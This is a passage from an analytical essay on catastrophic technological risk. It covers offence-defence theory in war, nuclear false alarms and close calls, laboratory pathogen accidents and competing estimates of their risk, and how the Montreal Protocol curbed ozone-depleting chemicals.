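| 1871–90 | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
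| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Defenders | Attackers | High |
| 1919–45 | Attackers | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

Van Evera concludes that war follows the real offence-defence balance loosely and leaders' beliefs about it very tightly. But he rates the real and perceived balance differently in only one row of the table, 1890–1918, so the table's only evidence that war follows beliefs more closely is the First World War.

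By 1914, machine guns, barbed wire, trenches and railways gave defenders an enormous advantage, yet all the European powers had adopted plans to attack, and many people expected a quick victory. That July, Russia and France mobilised early for fear of being caught unprepared. If Van Evera is right, governments can stumble into catastrophe by misjudging technology that makes them harder to conquer. The opposite mistake can also be dangerous. In the late 1930s Britain, France and the Soviet Union underestimated how effective attack would be, so German expansion frightened them less and they did less to combine against it.

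Van Evera calls his ratings "author's estimates". He gave each factor roughly the weight that standard histories give it. Knowing that a long peace followed 1815 may make it easier to see strong defences in that period. The ratings also depend on where the periods begin and end. He rates 1919–45 as favouring attackers, although he says that defenders had the military advantage until the late 1930s.

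One of Van Evera's two smaller tests looks at the United States, which has an ocean on either side. It fought other great powers three times in two hundred years, while Britain, France, Russia and Germany averaged five. Van Evera admits that democracy or the lack of great-power neighbours might explain the difference equally well.

In ancient China, the number of independent states fell from about two hundred in the eighth century BCE to seven in the late fifth and one in the late third. Van Evera takes this as a sign that attack was getting easier, and notes that war became far more savage over the same centuries. Bressler and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same history, because easier conquest eventually ended the wars. Van Evera considers the Chinese test weak, because historians know too little about the society to rule out other causes.

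### The opposite result from the same continent

Fearon prefers to judge the balance by how wars went. Defence was strong if evenly matched armies wore each other down for years, and attack was strong if their wars ended quickly in decisive battles. By this standard, defence was strong between 1648 and 1789, when European wars were frequent and bloody. Wars were fewer and, on average, less bloody between 1815 and 1914, when attack was stronger.

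His explanation is that strong offence makes the result of a war more extreme. An eighteenth-century king who lost a war might give up a border province, but after Napoleon and the mass army a ruler could lose the capital and the throne. Even greedy rulers dislike that risk. Van Evera thinks the logic is sound but replies that there are very few historical examples of leaders who reasoned this way.

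Fearon also objects to including diplomacy in the offence-defence balance. If defensive alliances count as strong defence, saying that strong defence brings peace is close to saying that states which try to avoid war have fewer wars. He argues that diplomacy accounts for virtually all of the result in an earlier version of Van Evera's test.

That criticism applies less clearly to the 1998 table. Suppose one expects a high level of war when attackers are favoured, a medium level when neither side is and a low level when defenders are. The military column then matches the recorded level of war in six of the eight periods, as does the column for all factors together. The more serious disagreement is over nineteenth-century armies, which Van Evera mostly rates as better at defending and Fearon as better at attacking.

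Fearon's measure also has a weakness, because wars can be short for reasons that have little to do with weapons. Bismarck stopped fighting Austria in 1866 partly because he feared that France or Russia would intervene. Governments presumably also start the wars they expect to win quickly, so the wars that happen are a biased sample of possible wars.

Fearon concedes that two patterns fit the usual view. Neighbouring states have fought each other much more often than distant ones, and the major powers have not fought one another since nuclear weapons made conquest so dangerous. Both patterns could have other causes, since neighbours also have more to quarrel about and much else changed after 1945.

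### Weapons and the way armies use them

Other critics doubt that technology determines the balance at all. According to a common rule, mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders. Keir Lieber tested this rule in 2000 against railways, improved rifles and artillery, tanks and nuclear weapons, and found it a poor guide to how wars went before the nuclear age.

Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that the outcome of battles depends most on how armies use their weapons, including whether troops spread out, use cover, and hold reserves well behind the front. The Germans broke through the British lines in March 1918, when armies still fought with the weapons of trench warfare. In July 1944 a large British tank attack in Normandy, Operation Goodwood, failed against a deep German defence. Anyone judging by the weapons alone would probably have predicted the opposite results.

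Drones have revived the argument, but Calcara and colleagues concluded in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022) that they had not given attackers a general advantage in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, because air defences and jamming could stop them. Those campaigns took place before Russia and Ukraine began using small explosive drones in huge numbers. But the early course of the war in Ukraine also fits Biddle's view. In September 2022, Ukraine took only weeks to recapture most of the Kharkiv region, where the Russian line was thin. By the following summer, the technology had changed much less than the depth of the defence, and Ukraine's offensive in the south stalled against minefields and prepared defences.

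### Statistical tests

Statistical studies use fixed rules in place of a historian's judgement, but they haven't settled the matter. In *Offense-Defense Theory*, Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005) tested the claim that the offence-defence balance is the "master key" to war and peace. They counted wars and militarised disputes (in which states threaten or use force against each other) across the international system and checked whether the counts changed with the balance. They also compared the theory with rival explanations of conflict, and their results cast doubt on it.

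Adams (2003), in *Attack and Conquer?*, reached a more favourable verdict, finding that technology was a significant predictor of both attack and conquest among great powers and nuclear states from 1800 to 1997. She treated deterrence (the ability to punish an attacker) as separate from defence (the ability to stop an attack).

These findings may be compatible, because the two studies count different things. Easier conquest could mean that more great powers are attacked or overrun without raising the total number of conflicts, most of which involve smaller states. Conquest should be more common when it is easy, almost by definition, so Adams's result for attacks is more informative than the result for conquests because it concerns what governments chose to do.

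Both kinds of study also have less evidence than they appear to, because military technology changes fundamentally only a few times in two centuries. A hundred yearly observations under one type of warfare are therefore closer to one observation than to a hundred. Each change also happens alongside others, such as the spread of nationalism or the end of an empire, so its effect is hard to isolate.

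### Six centuries of war deaths

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, uses a much longer record, a graph of the share of people who died in war each year from 1400 to 2013. The share swings widely from year to year but has almost no long-run trend, although armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. Because technology improved fairly smoothly, he finds it hard to see how it could explain these swings.

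Tabarrok makes the same case for computers and disease. The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, so a terrorist can now carry more computing power than IBM could then produce. Yet viruses and ransomware have not come to threaten a large share of the internet's economy. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude, with no noticeable change in biological attacks. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to change the offence-defence balance has to explain why it would differ from these earlier technologies.

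His tentative explanation is that attackers also have to defend. An invader must hold the territory it takes, and a hacker needs good security. If a new technology makes attack easier, everyone gets better at attacking and worse at defending, so the distribution of power may not change much.

Ben Stewart objected, in reply to Tabarrok, that deaths in war don't measure the balance. Cannon ended the dominance of castles, and machine guns and barbed wire strengthened defenders, whatever happened to the death rate. The First World War killed millions partly because defence was so strong that neither side could win quickly. Medicine also saves soldiers who would once have died of infected wounds, which could hide an increase in the power of weapons. Stewart accepts that the graph is evidence against a simple link between the balance and the amount of war, but the graph doesn't show that technology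 has no effect on the balance.

Governments keep their cyber operations secret, so outsiders can't easily tell whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Cheaper sequencing matters little for biological attacks if people don't carry them out because making and spreading a pathogen is hard, or because they don't want to.

Tabarrok's explanation also fails for the technologies that most worry Bostrom. Wei Dai pointed out that somebody who wants to destroy the world with an engineered disease has nothing to defend. Manheim concluded that if Tabarrok has explained the past correctly, biological weapons should worry us more, because what kept the balance stable would be missing. It is also missing from accidents, because a laboratory that lets a pathogen escape isn't weighing conquest against security.

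A long period of stability can also end abruptly if one part of the defence can't speed up. Suppose a country always needs 100 days to produce a vaccine. It can cope with a disease that takes a year to spread, and might cope with one that takes six months, but a disease that spreads in a month will do its damage before the vaccine is ready.

### A technology with no precedent

Weapons that nobody has used don't appear in a graph of deaths. The essayist Gwern gives the examples of Edward Teller's "backyard bomb", a nuclear weapon so large that its owner would not need to move it to the target, and bombs designed to leave long-lasting radioactive contamination. He sees no serious doubt that such weapons are feasible. Ordinary governments have no use for them, and fewer than ten governments have been in a position to consider building one. We can therefore infer very little from their absence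 about what an unusual government, or a private group with the same ability, would do.

An average can hide the risk of a rare but very deadly war. Suppose that since 1945 there has been a 1 in 500 chance each year of a war that kills 15 per cent of humanity. The expected toll is 0.03 per cent of the world's population a year, about the same as a Second World War every century. Yet the chance of getting from 1945 to 2026 without such a war would be about 85 per cent, and in that case the graph would look the same as it does now.

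If the yearly chance of a devastating war has been constant, those 81 years without one rule out a chance above about 3.6 per cent, by the usual 95 per cent standard. That limit is not very comforting, because at 3.6 per cent a year such a war would be more likely than not within 19 years. A technology invented next year would have no record from which to estimate a limit.

The record is evidence against assuming that every large advance in weapons brings disaster, and it shows that governments adapt. Fearon suggests that European leaders after Napoleon may have kept the peace because they understood what mass armies could do. If so, the calm after 1815 was partly due to leaders using ordinary diplomacy to respond to a dangerous innovation. But they had learned the danger from more than twenty years of war, and governments could not learn that way about a technology that could devastate civilisation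 the first time it went wrong.

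## Accident records from nuclear forces and laboratories

We can also learn about a dangerous technology from accidents that stop short of disaster, because they happen far more often than disasters do. Nuclear forces and biological laboratories keep some of the fullest records of such accidents. Most of the people in these records were doing their jobs and meant no harm.

### False alarms of nuclear attack

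On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike. Data from a simulated attack had got into the live warning system. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on declassified documents, software for testing NORAD's computers had somehow sent the simulation to the live display. Early press reports had blamed somebody for loading the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

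*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) relays the explanation of the incident that Harold Brown, the defence secretary, wrote for President Carter. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but the satellites and radars that should have picked them up were working normally and had detected nothing. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed the discrepancy. Their command posts could check NORAD's display because some of the sensors sent them data directly, and they dismissed the alarm in under six minutes. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off anyway, though the president was not aboard.

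At 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, then more eighteen seconds later. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and after that the Pentagon's display showed missiles from submarines. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) give three reasons why the officers didn't believe the warnings: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers made no sense as an attack, and the displays at different command posts didn't match.

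A faulty chip in the equipment that assembled NORAD's messages caused the false warnings. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same form as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip turned some of the zeros into 2s at random, and NORAD's staff could not see what they were sending. When NORAD ran the system again on 6 June to find the fault, the false warnings came back and the bomber crews started their engines again.

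The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of checking such warnings, judged them false because he thought nobody would start a war with just five missiles. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the satellite had detected sunlight reflected off high clouds, because it was in line with the sun and a missile field in Montana at that moment. This is a reconstruction, but it fits with the Soviet Union apparently adding a satellite with a different angle of view the following year.

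Soviet leaders probably planned to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching missiles, and several levels of command above Petrov would have assessed the satellite warning before any launch. The popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war assumes that Soviet leaders would have launched on that warning alone. Forden and his co-authors consider it unclear who had authority to launch at the time. Much of what outsiders know about that night comes from Petrov himself.

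The American alarms are much better documented, but the sources still conflict. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert in November 1979, whereas Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert. In a famous story, an aide woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning and eventually told him that 2,200 missiles were coming. The story comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who had heard it from Brzezinski. The National Security Archive dated the call to November 1979, and Kimball dates it to June 1980. The time of the call fits June, but the exercise tape in Gates's version fits November, so Gates may have combined two events.

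Investigators also disagreed about how dangerous the alarms were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war in June 1980. But the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the US government for Congress, wrote in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis", and testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

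Both views could be right. Running bombers' engines is far short of starting a war, but a Soviet officer who saw it might have raised his own side's alert. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists asked whether alerts on the two sides could set each other off, a Pentagon official said only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

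### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. Their parts interact in complex ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that each step follows quickly from the last, so a fault spreads before anybody has understood it. A university is complex but has time to correct most of its mistakes, and a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power station has both features, so several small failures can combine in a way that nobody foresaw.

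Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station. A valve stuck open, a light on the control panel indicated that it had closed, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling water because they thought the reactor had too much. Perrow doubted that more safety devices would solve the problem, because each one makes the system more complex. He also thought that complexity and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of management, because complexity requires people on the spot to improvise, while tight coupling requires everyone to follow a central plan immediately.

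A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied organisations that seemed to do better than Perrow's theory would suggest, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They credited this to leaders who put safety first, spare equipment and people, constant training, and letting whoever knew most take charge in an emergency. On an aircraft carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a problem on the deck can stop a landing. But a carrier's crew lands aircraft every day and learns from its mistakes, which isn't possible with nuclear war.

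In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear forces. He chose a case that seemed to favour the Berkeley group, since these forces were well funded and disciplined and had never started a war by accident. But he found many close calls in the archives. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, a guard at an air base in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing the fence, which he mistook for an intruder, and raised the alarm for sabotage. This set off the wrong alarm at a base in Wisconsin, where pilots prepared to take off in fighters with nuclear weapons until an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

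Another of Sagan's cases supports Perrow's point about safety devices. The US Air Force kept a bomber flying near its radar station at Thule in Greenland so that, if the station went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it. In January 1968 the bomber on this duty crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the station, NORAD would have lost contact with the station and the bomber at the same time, as it might in a real attack.

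Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. He also found that the military learned less from its close calls than it should have. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his view, officials blamed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 on a wrong tape or a cheap chip, when the fault lay partly in the design of the command system.

La Porte replied that Sagan had attacked a straw man, because the Berkeley group had never claimed that good organisations don't fail. Sagan's evidence shows that unforeseen failures were common, but not how likely any of them was to cause a war. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable but didn't give their frequency either, so 81 years without a nuclear war don't refute his theory. The alarm of June 1980 fits both Perrow's theory and the Berkeley group's, since a bad chip and a badly designed message combined in a way nobody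 had expected, and a second source of data caught the error.

### Laboratory infections and escapes

Nobody has a complete count of laboratory accidents. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, a catalogue of the more dangerous ones, notes that earlier lists were incomplete, partly because they relied on self-reporting. According to *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific*, often nobody finds out how an infection happened.

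A survey cited in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* found 309 incidents between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal. About 69 per cent were associated with procedural errors by staff. The same review lists six escapes of the SARS virus from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and China. In the Chinese case, a student's mother caught the virus and died.

Accident rates are better known in countries where reporting is compulsory. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) cites 639 reports of releases in the United States from 2004 to 2010. Eleven involved infections, none of which was fatal or spread to anyone else. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) counts 40 confirmed exposures in 2022, or 3.8 per 100 active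 licences, with two suspected infections.

Experienced people still make mistakes. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine infections, mostly among well-educated people with years of practice. Such people may also do most of the work, so this doesn't show that experience is useless. Six of the nine infections were with *Salmonella* or *E. coli*, which are very unlikely to start a pandemic.

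In 2005, laboratories in 18 countries accidentally received samples of H2N2 influenza in kits for routine quality tests. That type had not circulated since 1968, so younger people had no immunity to it. Health authorities told the laboratories to destroy the samples, according to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*.

### The influenza pandemic of 1977

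One pandemic probably came from researchers. The H1N1 type of influenza had stopped circulating among people in 1957. In May 1977 it reappeared in north-east China, and it soon spread to the Soviet Union and then the rest of the world. Most of those who fell ill were under about 25, because older people had been exposed to the virus before.

*The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* explains that this virus's genes were almost identical to those of strains from 1950. Influenza viruses change constantly as they spread, so two decades of unnoticed circulation would have made it very different. Scientists had almost certainly kept it in a freezer during that time.

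How the virus got out is much less certain. It could have escaped in a laboratory accident or from a trial of a vaccine made with live, weakened virus. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* notes that many samples from the outbreak grew poorly at some temperatures, which is typical of work on such vaccines. In 1976 a World Health Organization meeting urged extreme caution with live vaccines made from a different H1N1 strain, after hearing that investigators outside western Europe planned to test some. This makes a trial plausible, but nobody has identified one that released the virus. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* treats all the laboratory theories as unconfirmed.

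If it was a vaccine trial, the people who ran it may have carried it out exactly as planned and still caused a pandemic while trying to prevent one. The disease was mostly mild in young people, and the excess deaths were largely among older people. Estimates of the death toll vary widely but are far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation. We can't use COVID-19 to determine how often laboratories start pandemics, because its origin is still disputed.

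### Two estimates of the risk from pathogen research

In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the health-security researcher Thomas Inglesby called for a moratorium on research that creates new potential pandemic pathogens. Their main concern was experiments that made bird flu spread between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. Registered American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, had reported four infections over a combined 2,044 years of work, or about 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that such an infection would start a pandemic at 5 to 60 per cent. Multiplying the two rates gives a chance of between one in 10,000 and one in 850 that a laboratory would start a pandemic in a given year.

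Ron Fouchier, who led some of the ferret research in Rotterdam, estimated in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that his laboratory would cause an infection that spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. He started from the same American data but reached this very different figure by making a series of reductions.

| Fouchier's reason for lowering the risk | Size of the reduction |
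|---|---|
| None of the four infections involved a virus, so he assumes fewer than one | 4 times |
| He counts risk per worker, for ten workers, instead of per laboratory | 3.4 times |
| Stricter containment and training than usual | 10 times |
| Vaccinated staff | 2.9 times |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 times |
| Less virus given off by vaccinated and treated staff | 100 times |
| Quarantine | 100 times |
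| Virus less well suited to spreading among people | 2 times |

Together these make his estimate about 40 million times lower. Most of the gap comes from the two factors of 100 and the factor of ten, and very little comes from better data on past infections. Fouchier calls the factor of ten an assumption, because nobody has measured how much the extra precautions help.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, dispute nearly every row. They point out that finding no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a true rate of up to 3/2,044, or 0.15 per cent, which is only slightly below their original figure of 0.2 per cent. They think vaccines and drugs might cut the amount of virus an infected person gives off by a factor of five to eight, if the drugs work on the new strain and the person gets them in time. Some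 of the data behind the 0.2 per cent figure already came from laboratories that vaccinated and treated their staff, so Fouchier counts part of that benefit twice.

They also object to Fouchier's claim that the virus would spread poorly among people. The research was supposed to show which viruses might cause a human pandemic, and he had once described his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

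The most serious problem is that Fouchier multiplies his safeguards as though they would fail independently. He credits drugs and quarantine with cutting the risk 500-fold between them, but both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, they can't cut the risk more than tenfold, however well they work. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite a simulation in which the chance of missing an infection was 5 to 15 per cent. In three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent dangerous material out of high containment because they believed it was harmless, so the safeguards at the original laboratory no longer applied.

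Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure is probably too high for a laboratory like Fouchier's, and they agree that an assessment should take some account of its extra precautions. If one starts from 0.15 per cent and accepts Fouchier's factor of ten for containment and a factor of eight for reduced spread, but none of his other adjustments, the chance of a pandemic is between one in 90,000 and one in 1.1 million per laboratory-year. For 100 laboratories over 50 years, the three sets of assumptions give the following totals.

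| Assumptions | Chance of at least one pandemic |
|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby's | 39% to more than 99% |
| The compromise above | 0.5% to 5% |
| Fouchier's upper figure | About one in 7 million |

A programme of this size is hypothetical, but it shows why Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, worried about whole research programmes even when each accident is unlikely. The earlier pathogen example needed one devastating escape per 2,200 laboratory-years to count as catastrophic by default. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range includes that rate, but on their assumptions a pandemic would kill 15 per cent of humanity only if infections and the death rate were both near the very top of their ranges.

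Fouchier reasonably argues that research could be worth some risk if it helped to prevent an influenza pandemic, since natural ones have occurred about every 30 years. Lipsitch and Inglesby doubt the benefit, because nobody has shown that mutations found in ferrets reliably predict which viruses threaten people.

Policy has alternated between restricting this work and allowing it. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* reports that the researchers themselves paused the work in January 2012, initially for 60 days and eventually for about a year. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the US government paused new funding in October 2014 and lifted the pause in December 2017 with a new review system. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to end federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research (work that gives a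 pathogen new abilities) in countries such as China and Iran. The order also required agencies to suspend such research in the US until a new policy was ready.

### What a clean record proves

Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure of 3/2,044 follows the general rule that, after *n* years without a disaster, the highest yearly risk not ruled out by the usual 5 per cent standard is about 3/*n*. If a disaster has a constant chance *p* each year, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For small *p*, this equals 5 per cent when *p* is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

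The earlier limit on the yearly risk of a devastating war came from this rule. For nuclear war over the same 81 years, the rule gives an upper limit of 3/81, or about 3.7 per cent a year. The true risk could be far lower, but lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 years without a nuclear war.

Even the 3.7 per cent figure depends on generous assumptions. It is not adjusted for the fact that people killed in a nuclear war could not do the calculation. It also assumes that every year was equally dangerous, though the Soviet Union had no bomb until 1949. If nearly all the danger fell in the 40 years after that, the limit for those years would be about 7.5 per cent.

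### Close calls as evidence

Close calls can help in estimating risk because they are more common than accidents. Hart and Goldwater found that between January 1979 and June 1980, American officers met 147 times to assess possible threats to North America. Four of these cases went to a conference of more senior people, and none went to the president. Four cases are too few to show that the system filters out mistakes reliably, since the same statistical method can't rule out a chance as high as 53 per cent that the next case to reach that conference would have gone to the president.

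The alarms also came at times when few people expected war. NORAD estimated that its equipment sent out false information two or three times a year. Suppose a real attack would always produce a warning. If an officer thinks the chance of an attack today is one in a million, a warning should raise that estimate to about one in 7,000. If the officer already thinks the chance is one in 100 because there is a crisis, the same warning should raise it to about 60 per cent. In the earlier example of a first strike, a suspicion of just over 10 per cent was enough to make attacking the better choice.

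A close call is therefore more reassuring when the safeguard that worked would also work in a crisis. Separate satellites and radars would still help, provided they were running and officers had time to check them. Petrov relied partly on a feeling that the attack was absurd, and that kind of judgement might fail in a crisis. He could easily have reasoned differently if the satellite had shown 500 missiles.

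NORAD fixed the faults it found. It built a separate site for testing software, stopped using the attack format for its test messages, and gave its staff a display of what they were sending. GAO put the cost of the repairs at over $16 million, for problems that included a faulty 46-cent chip. In 1985 GAO reported that false events were still occurring.

Brown told Carter in November 1979 that the same accident could not happen again. After a different accident the following June, he warned the president that "another, unrelated malfunction" might someday cause a further false alert.

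## Harm that adds up: ozone-depleting chemicals and experiments on collective risk

When billions of people cause harm by using a product exactly as its makers intended, there is no faulty part for engineers to find and replace. Bostrom calls this a Type-2b vulnerability. His example is an action that saves each person a fraction *X* of a year's income but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. He guesses that an *X* of less than 1 per cent would be tempting enough, which fits with how little most people give to global charity, though he allows that people might give up more to avoid contributing to a disaster than to do good.

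An example with invented numbers shows why self-interest would restrain hardly anyone. Suppose one person in a world of eight billion thinks the share who will take the action is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 60 per cent. The chance that this person's own choice tips the total past half is one in 1.6 billion. If devastation would cost them 40 years' income, refraining is worth less than one second's income to them, while an *X* of 1 per cent is worth more than three days' income. But if everybody else would lose as much, taking the action costs the world an average of 200 years' income.

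The calculation changes when one actor decides for many people. A government or firm that controlled a quarter of all use would have a one in two chance of settling the outcome by itself, so it might stop out of self-interest alone. This helps to explain how the world dealt with ozone-depleting chemicals, the best-known case of action against this kind of harm.

### How a safe product damaged the ozone layer

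Refrigerators in the 1920s used poisonous gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues, working for General Motors, found a replacement, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are non-flammable and not poisonous in ordinary use. Midgley demonstrated this in 1930 by inhaling a lungful and using it to blow out a candle. Manufacturers later put CFCs into air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and used them to clean electronic parts.

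CFCs are useful because they hardly react with anything, which is also why they stay in the air for decades. When the chemist James Lovelock measured them over the Atlantic in the early 1970s, he and his co-authors wrote that their presence posed "no conceivable hazard".

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out in 1974 what eventually happens to them. The gases drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to break off chlorine atoms. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

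Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can start the cycle again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet radiation reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages plants. In *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, Rowland (1995) recalls sending the unpublished paper to the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen, who invited him to lecture on it in Stockholm that April.

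The United States and a few other countries banned CFCs in most spray cans in the late 1970s, but manufacturers disputed the science, and other uses of CFCs kept growing. In 1985, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. Crutzen (1997), in *The stratospheric ozone hole*, called this discovery one of the greatest surprises in the history of the atmospheric sciences. Models had predicted a slow, modest thinning because they left out the reactions on icy clouds that turn chlorine into a much more destructive form.

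CFCs resembled two of Bostrom's types at different times. Until 1974 their danger was unknown, so even a perfectly coordinated world would have gone on using them, much as in a Type-0 case. After that, anyone who bought a spray can got all of the convenience while the damage was spread across everyone, as in Type-2b.

### Why the Montreal Protocol succeeded

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Scientists had not yet proved that chlorine caused the Antarctic ozone hole. As the evidence grew much stronger over the next few years, governments moved from halving CFC use to ending it, and industrial countries stopped nearly all production by 1996. Every UN member state has since joined the protocol.

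In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals would cost the United States about $21 billion over the following decades and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If only the United States had cut its use, its benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion. These estimates depend heavily on the value placed on a life saved many decades later, but even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, the benefits of acting alone would have exceeded the cost.

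The $21 billion was about half a per cent of one year's American output at the time, so *X* was very small in this case. A small *X* can still tempt people who don't expect their own choice to matter, but it also makes a ban cheap for a government that decides for all of them. Bostrom's example is therefore most dangerous where each user's saving is large, or where no government can stop people taking the action.

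Few firms made CFCs, and DuPont alone accounted for about a quarter of world production, so governments could regulate the factories and leave the owners of refrigerators alone. DuPont announced its support for international limits in 1986. It expected to sell the substitutes, and a worldwide rule would prevent competitors from undercutting it with CFCs.

The treaty also changed the incentives of countries that might have stayed out. It took effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no country had to make cuts while most of the market remained outside the treaty. Members then had to restrict trade in CFCs with non-members. Developing countries got ten extra years to make the cuts and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for them.

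In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the findings became public. Air monitoring revealed a violation that did not appear in official production figures. Such detection is possible only when a banned product leaves a distinctive trace.

NASA Earth Observatory quotes the atmospheric scientist Richard Stolarski as saying he hadn't expected the Montreal Protocol to work as well as it did. The treaty's advantages are easier to see now than they were in 1987.

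### The world avoided

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (2009), Newman, Oman, Stolarski and colleagues simulated a world without the treaty, using a model that links atmospheric chemistry with temperature and winds. They assumed that no government ever regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and that production grew by 3 per cent a year. At that rate production doubles about every 23 years, so by 2065 it would be twelve times its 1980 level.

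In the simulation, the world loses 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. The polar ozone holes last all year. Ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere stays roughly constant until about 2053, then falls almost to zero within five years, because the air there becomes cold enough for the same chemical reactions on cloud particles that cause the Antarctic hole. By 2060, the radiation that burns skin has more than doubled in summer in the northern mid-latitudes, where much of humanity lives.

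The negotiators in 1987 knew nothing of this tropical collapse, so fear of it can't explain why they agreed.

*The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (Young, Harper and colleagues, 2021) added the effect on plants. Forests and soils absorb about 30 per cent of the carbon dioxide that people emit, and stronger ultraviolet radiation would slow plant growth. Using the same 3 per cent growth rate, the study estimated that damage to plants would leave an extra 115 to 235 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air by the end of this century, warming the planet by a further 0.5 to 1 degree Celsius. According to Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance*, the total extra warming would be 2.5 degrees. Most of the rest would come from the CFCs themselves, which are powerful greenhouse gases.

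Young told Eos that, by about 2100, plants in the simulation were taking up only 15 per cent as much carbon as in a world with the treaty. The figure describes how much extra carbon the land stores, not how much plants grow, so it doesn't mean that harvests would fall by 85 per cent. It also depends on how badly such strong radiation would harm whole forests, which nobody has been able to observe.

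### Would it have devastated civilisation?

Skin cancer would kill far less than 15 per cent of humanity, the death toll in Bostrom's threshold. The US Environmental Protection Agency has estimated that protecting the ozone layer will prevent about 2.3 million skin-cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100, well under 1 per cent of those people. An extra 2.5 degrees of warming would be very harmful, but it is far less than the 15 or 20 degrees in Bostrom's "worse global warming".

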